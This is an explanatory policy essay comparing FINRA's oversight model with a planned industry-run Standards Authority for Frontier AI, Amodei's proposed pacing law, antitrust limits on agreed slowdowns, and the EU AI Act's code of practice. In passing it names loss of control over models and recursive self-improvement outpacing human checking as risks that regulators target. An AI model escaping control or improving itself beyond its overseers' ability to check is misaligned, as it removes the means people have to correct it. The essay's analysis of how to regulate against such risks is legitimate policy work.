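
Suppose a small brokerage sells risky bonds to pensioners who cannot afford to lose the money. Like almost all brokerages, the firm had to join FINRA before it could deal with the public. It pays FINRA fees that depend on its revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's inspectors can demand its records, and a disciplinary panel can fine, suspend or expel it. Expulsion would usually put the firm out of business.

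A private organisation can exercise this much power only if a public agency can overrule it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises each part of this process. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject or change them. The brokerage can appeal against its punishment within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

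FINRA's board must also have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it, and small firms elect some of the industry's governors.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three developers were already discussing a joint body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal.

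By then the three developers had lost the government as a partner. According to The Information's account, as summarised by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the developers would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

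The Authority would set rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's testing centre had too few resources and wanted to supplement its work.

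The group was also considering people to lead it. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House AI adviser until June and a venture capitalist before that. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's centre but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted everyone it was considering.

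Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. Compared with its model, the Authority lacks most of what makes a rule stick:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokerages | Voluntary, later a condition of US sales | Three founders, with rules for others undecided |
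| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | No published budget |
| Rule-making | Subject to the SEC's approval | Under federal oversight | By the Authority alone |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once reviews are compulsory | None published |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Candidates under discussion |

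The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reviewed the results of the September appeals. It mentioned the voluntary accord at the White House, but no standards body and no new law.

Meta and most open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though they might later if their models became strong enough. Meta could presumably refuse, since no law would require it to take part. The Authority could still gain influence if, for example, insurers, government buyers or cloud companies began to require its approval. A requirement from cloud companies would raise questions about fairness to competitors, because Google is both a founder of the Authority and one of the largest cloud companies.

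### What would make such a body trustworthy

In July, when a government role still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* listed five problems that the designers of a FINRA-style body would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Most of these are harder to solve if the government has no role in the body.

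Independence would be difficult because the companies would pay their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the investments they were selling, and many of the ratings proved far too high. FINRA has the same conflict, but it has thousands of members and could lose one without much damage to its budget. If three developers shared the Authority's costs equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving.

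The Council on Foreign Relations proposes letting companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. This is sensible, because a developer gains much more from influencing the pass mark than from influencing the choice of computers. However, someone else would have to pay for the standards, and the Authority has no obvious source of public money.

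Access to models matters at least as much. Developers currently let outsiders test one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. An Authority without legal powers would depend on the same arrangement, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse it access to the next model.

A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an attractive target for spies, and some of its findings might have to be classified. It would need a secure way to share those findings with the government, which is one reason for formal ties between the two. But the closer its ties to American intelligence agencies, the less likely other countries would be to accept its judgments. The public may not trust it either if it tests for cyberattacks but ignores worries about jobs and privacy.

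Any regulator would have trouble measuring AI models. Benchmarks become less useful over time, results are uncertain, and a certificate describes only the model as tested, which the developer may update the next day.

### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would go much further than the Standards Authority. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first, but wants developers to slow down enough to make each model safe. His plan has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes in more detail:

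- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in large banks.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
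- Developers could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, which would otherwise gain from an American slowdown.

The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves faster than people can check the results. Its effect depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a developer produces a new frontier model every 180 days and works twice as fast with it as without any AI, a 90-day wait would reduce its progress by at most a quarter, and a 60-day wait by at most a sixth. The actual loss would be smaller because the developer could keep using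 its older models during the wait. Patel's amendment, which would require the developer to release the model publicly during that time, would not change these figures.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, and on the same assumptions it would lose about 4% of its progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. The company had also postponed the start of training for its next model from November until at least January, and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when American developers are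 rarely more than a few months apart.

That delay probably hurt Anthropic more than the 14-day rule will. But Anthropic calls these measures experiments, so it can end them at any time.

### Criticism from opposite directions

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He had been making the charge for more than a year. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules it wanted and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. In November 2026 he objected more specifically that testing and reporting have fixed costs, which a large developer can spread over a single family of models, but which a business that adapts many small models for its own use would have to pay repeatedly.

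Some former employees criticised the developers for nearly the opposite reason. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in early September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Days later Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out.

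Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger for commercial gain, while Coxon thinks the danger is real and AI companies are taking reckless risks. Their disagreement matters for whether to regulate at all, but both criticisms are reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios in June that a sport needs a referee who does not play for one of the teams (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Axios, 2026).

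The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, so he has an interest too. But he accepted that safety rules were needed and objected to who was writing them, and Cohere had already signed the EU's code.

### Who would bear the cost

Sacks is right that fixed costs hurt small companies most. If assessments, tests and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which SemiAnalysis estimates at $65 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million.

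But few such start-ups would have to pay, because Amodei's rules and Hassabis's both exempt developers well behind the frontier, including nearly everyone who adapts small models for business. Sacks's example therefore applies only if Congress makes the exemption too narrow. A start-up that reaches the frontier will probably have spent a great deal on computing. If it spends $1 billion a year, the same $20 million adds only 2% to that.

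Delays before release could be harder on newcomers. Anthropic can keep selling its older models while testers examine a new one. A start-up with a single product has nothing to sell during the review, so if it spends $30 million a month, a 30-day review costs it $30 million before it has a customer. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by testing a newcomer's first model sooner or paying for the test.

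The waiting period, by contrast, would mainly restrict the leaders. It would apply to a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a developer that had only caught up might not have to wait. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose this rule first. It is less clear whom Amodei's fifth principle would favor. A limit on capability would let followers catch up with Anthropic while it waited, but could also keep them below the limit if they could not afford the safety work needed to pass it.

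Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can add to. Large companies often prefer one national rule that overrides state laws, so this doesn't look like an attempt to make compliance easier for Anthropic. But rules that differ by state would be harder for a start-up to follow than for a company with a large legal department.

Hassabis would update the threshold as models improve, which would keep most developers behind the frontier exempt. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a better one appears. A fixed threshold would still cover that model, but would soon cover smaller developers too. If open-weight models remain about four months behind, a threshold set at the December 2026 frontier would cover some of them by April 2027. Safety advocates would welcome that, but Sacks would have a stronger case by then, and no threshold can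 fully satisfy both sides.

The tests would be the easiest part to capture. A requirement to monitor every user, for instance, suits a company that sells access through an API but is impossible for one that publishes its model's weights. Such a test might be justified for a very dangerous model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should not decide that, because they would benefit from excluding a competitor. The September plan would not prevent them from deciding it.

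### Whether competitors may agree to wait

American competition law treats the parts of these plans differently. A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, and competitors may jointly lobby Congress for a law that delays everyone's. But section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against competitors who simply agree to supply less. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to release nothing for 90 days would be close to that.

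A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and left such arguments to Congress. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by tying each delay to a specific test, so that a model went on sale as soon as it passed. That would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, though no court has ruled on such an arrangement.

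Common technical standards carry less antitrust risk, since they often help customers and courts weigh that benefit against any harm. But competitors can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court held that their role in writing the code did not protect them from liability. Open-weight developers could bring a similar case if the Authority wrote a test mainly to exclude them.

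The White House's instruction to the developers to agree among themselves also gives them little protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval from officials does not make an illegal agreement lawful. Formal government supervision can protect an agreement. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange's members to charge fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over those commissions. A president can also give some voluntary agreements legal protection under the Defense Production Act.

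The lack of a public agency therefore weakens the Authority even if its founders are sincere. The power to coordinate a slowdown was one of the most important in Hassabis's plan, and a private body of competitors is badly placed to use it. The lack of a public agency also makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to dismiss than it was in July, when Hassabis wanted federal oversight. Amodei's plan is less vulnerable, because a legislature would write the law and the government could enforce it against Anthropic.

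### The EU's code of practice

The EU began with a law, the AI Act, which has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 but describes their duties in broad terms. The code of practice explains in more detail how to carry out those duties.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, rather than the developers, to lead the drafting. Between September 2024 and July 2025 the experts took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers, copyright holders and campaign groups, and published three drafts before the final version. The leading developers still had plenty of influence. They had separate workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticized as privileged access.

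The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter covers the documents a developer keeps for regulators and for companies that build on its model. The copyright chapter requires a policy for respecting authors' rights, including by following websites' instructions to software not to collect their contents. Both chapters apply to general-purpose models of all sizes, though the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties.

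The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, though its developer can argue otherwise. The developer must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report on an incident is two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms.

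The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, along with smaller developers such as Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected strongly to the copyright rules. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

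The smaller companies' signatures are only limited evidence that a safety code need not favour the largest developers, because most of those companies had no model above the threshold and so took on none of the costly safety duties.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, though this is not conclusive proof. Meta, which refused to sign, must show compliance in some other way and may therefore face more questions from the Commission. Refusing to join the American Authority, by contrast, would have no legal consequences.

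For the first year, the Commission could not fine these developers, and it promised to help signatories that had not yet met all their commitments. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a day before the White House announced that its own framework, still unpublished, was ready. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of its revenue. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

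Four months is short for a case of this kind, because the Commission must set out its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before it can impose a fine. It also has to recruit enough people who can evaluate a frontier model, competing with companies that pay far more.

The EU lets developers release models without prior approval. A developer submits its safety report around launch, and the Commission can intervene afterwards. This avoids the long wait that a start-up might face under a licensing system, but leaves customers exposed if the developer has missed something. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. If Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its strongest model for its own research in California, European regulators have little authority over it, whereas Amodei's proposed law would cover that model from the start of training.
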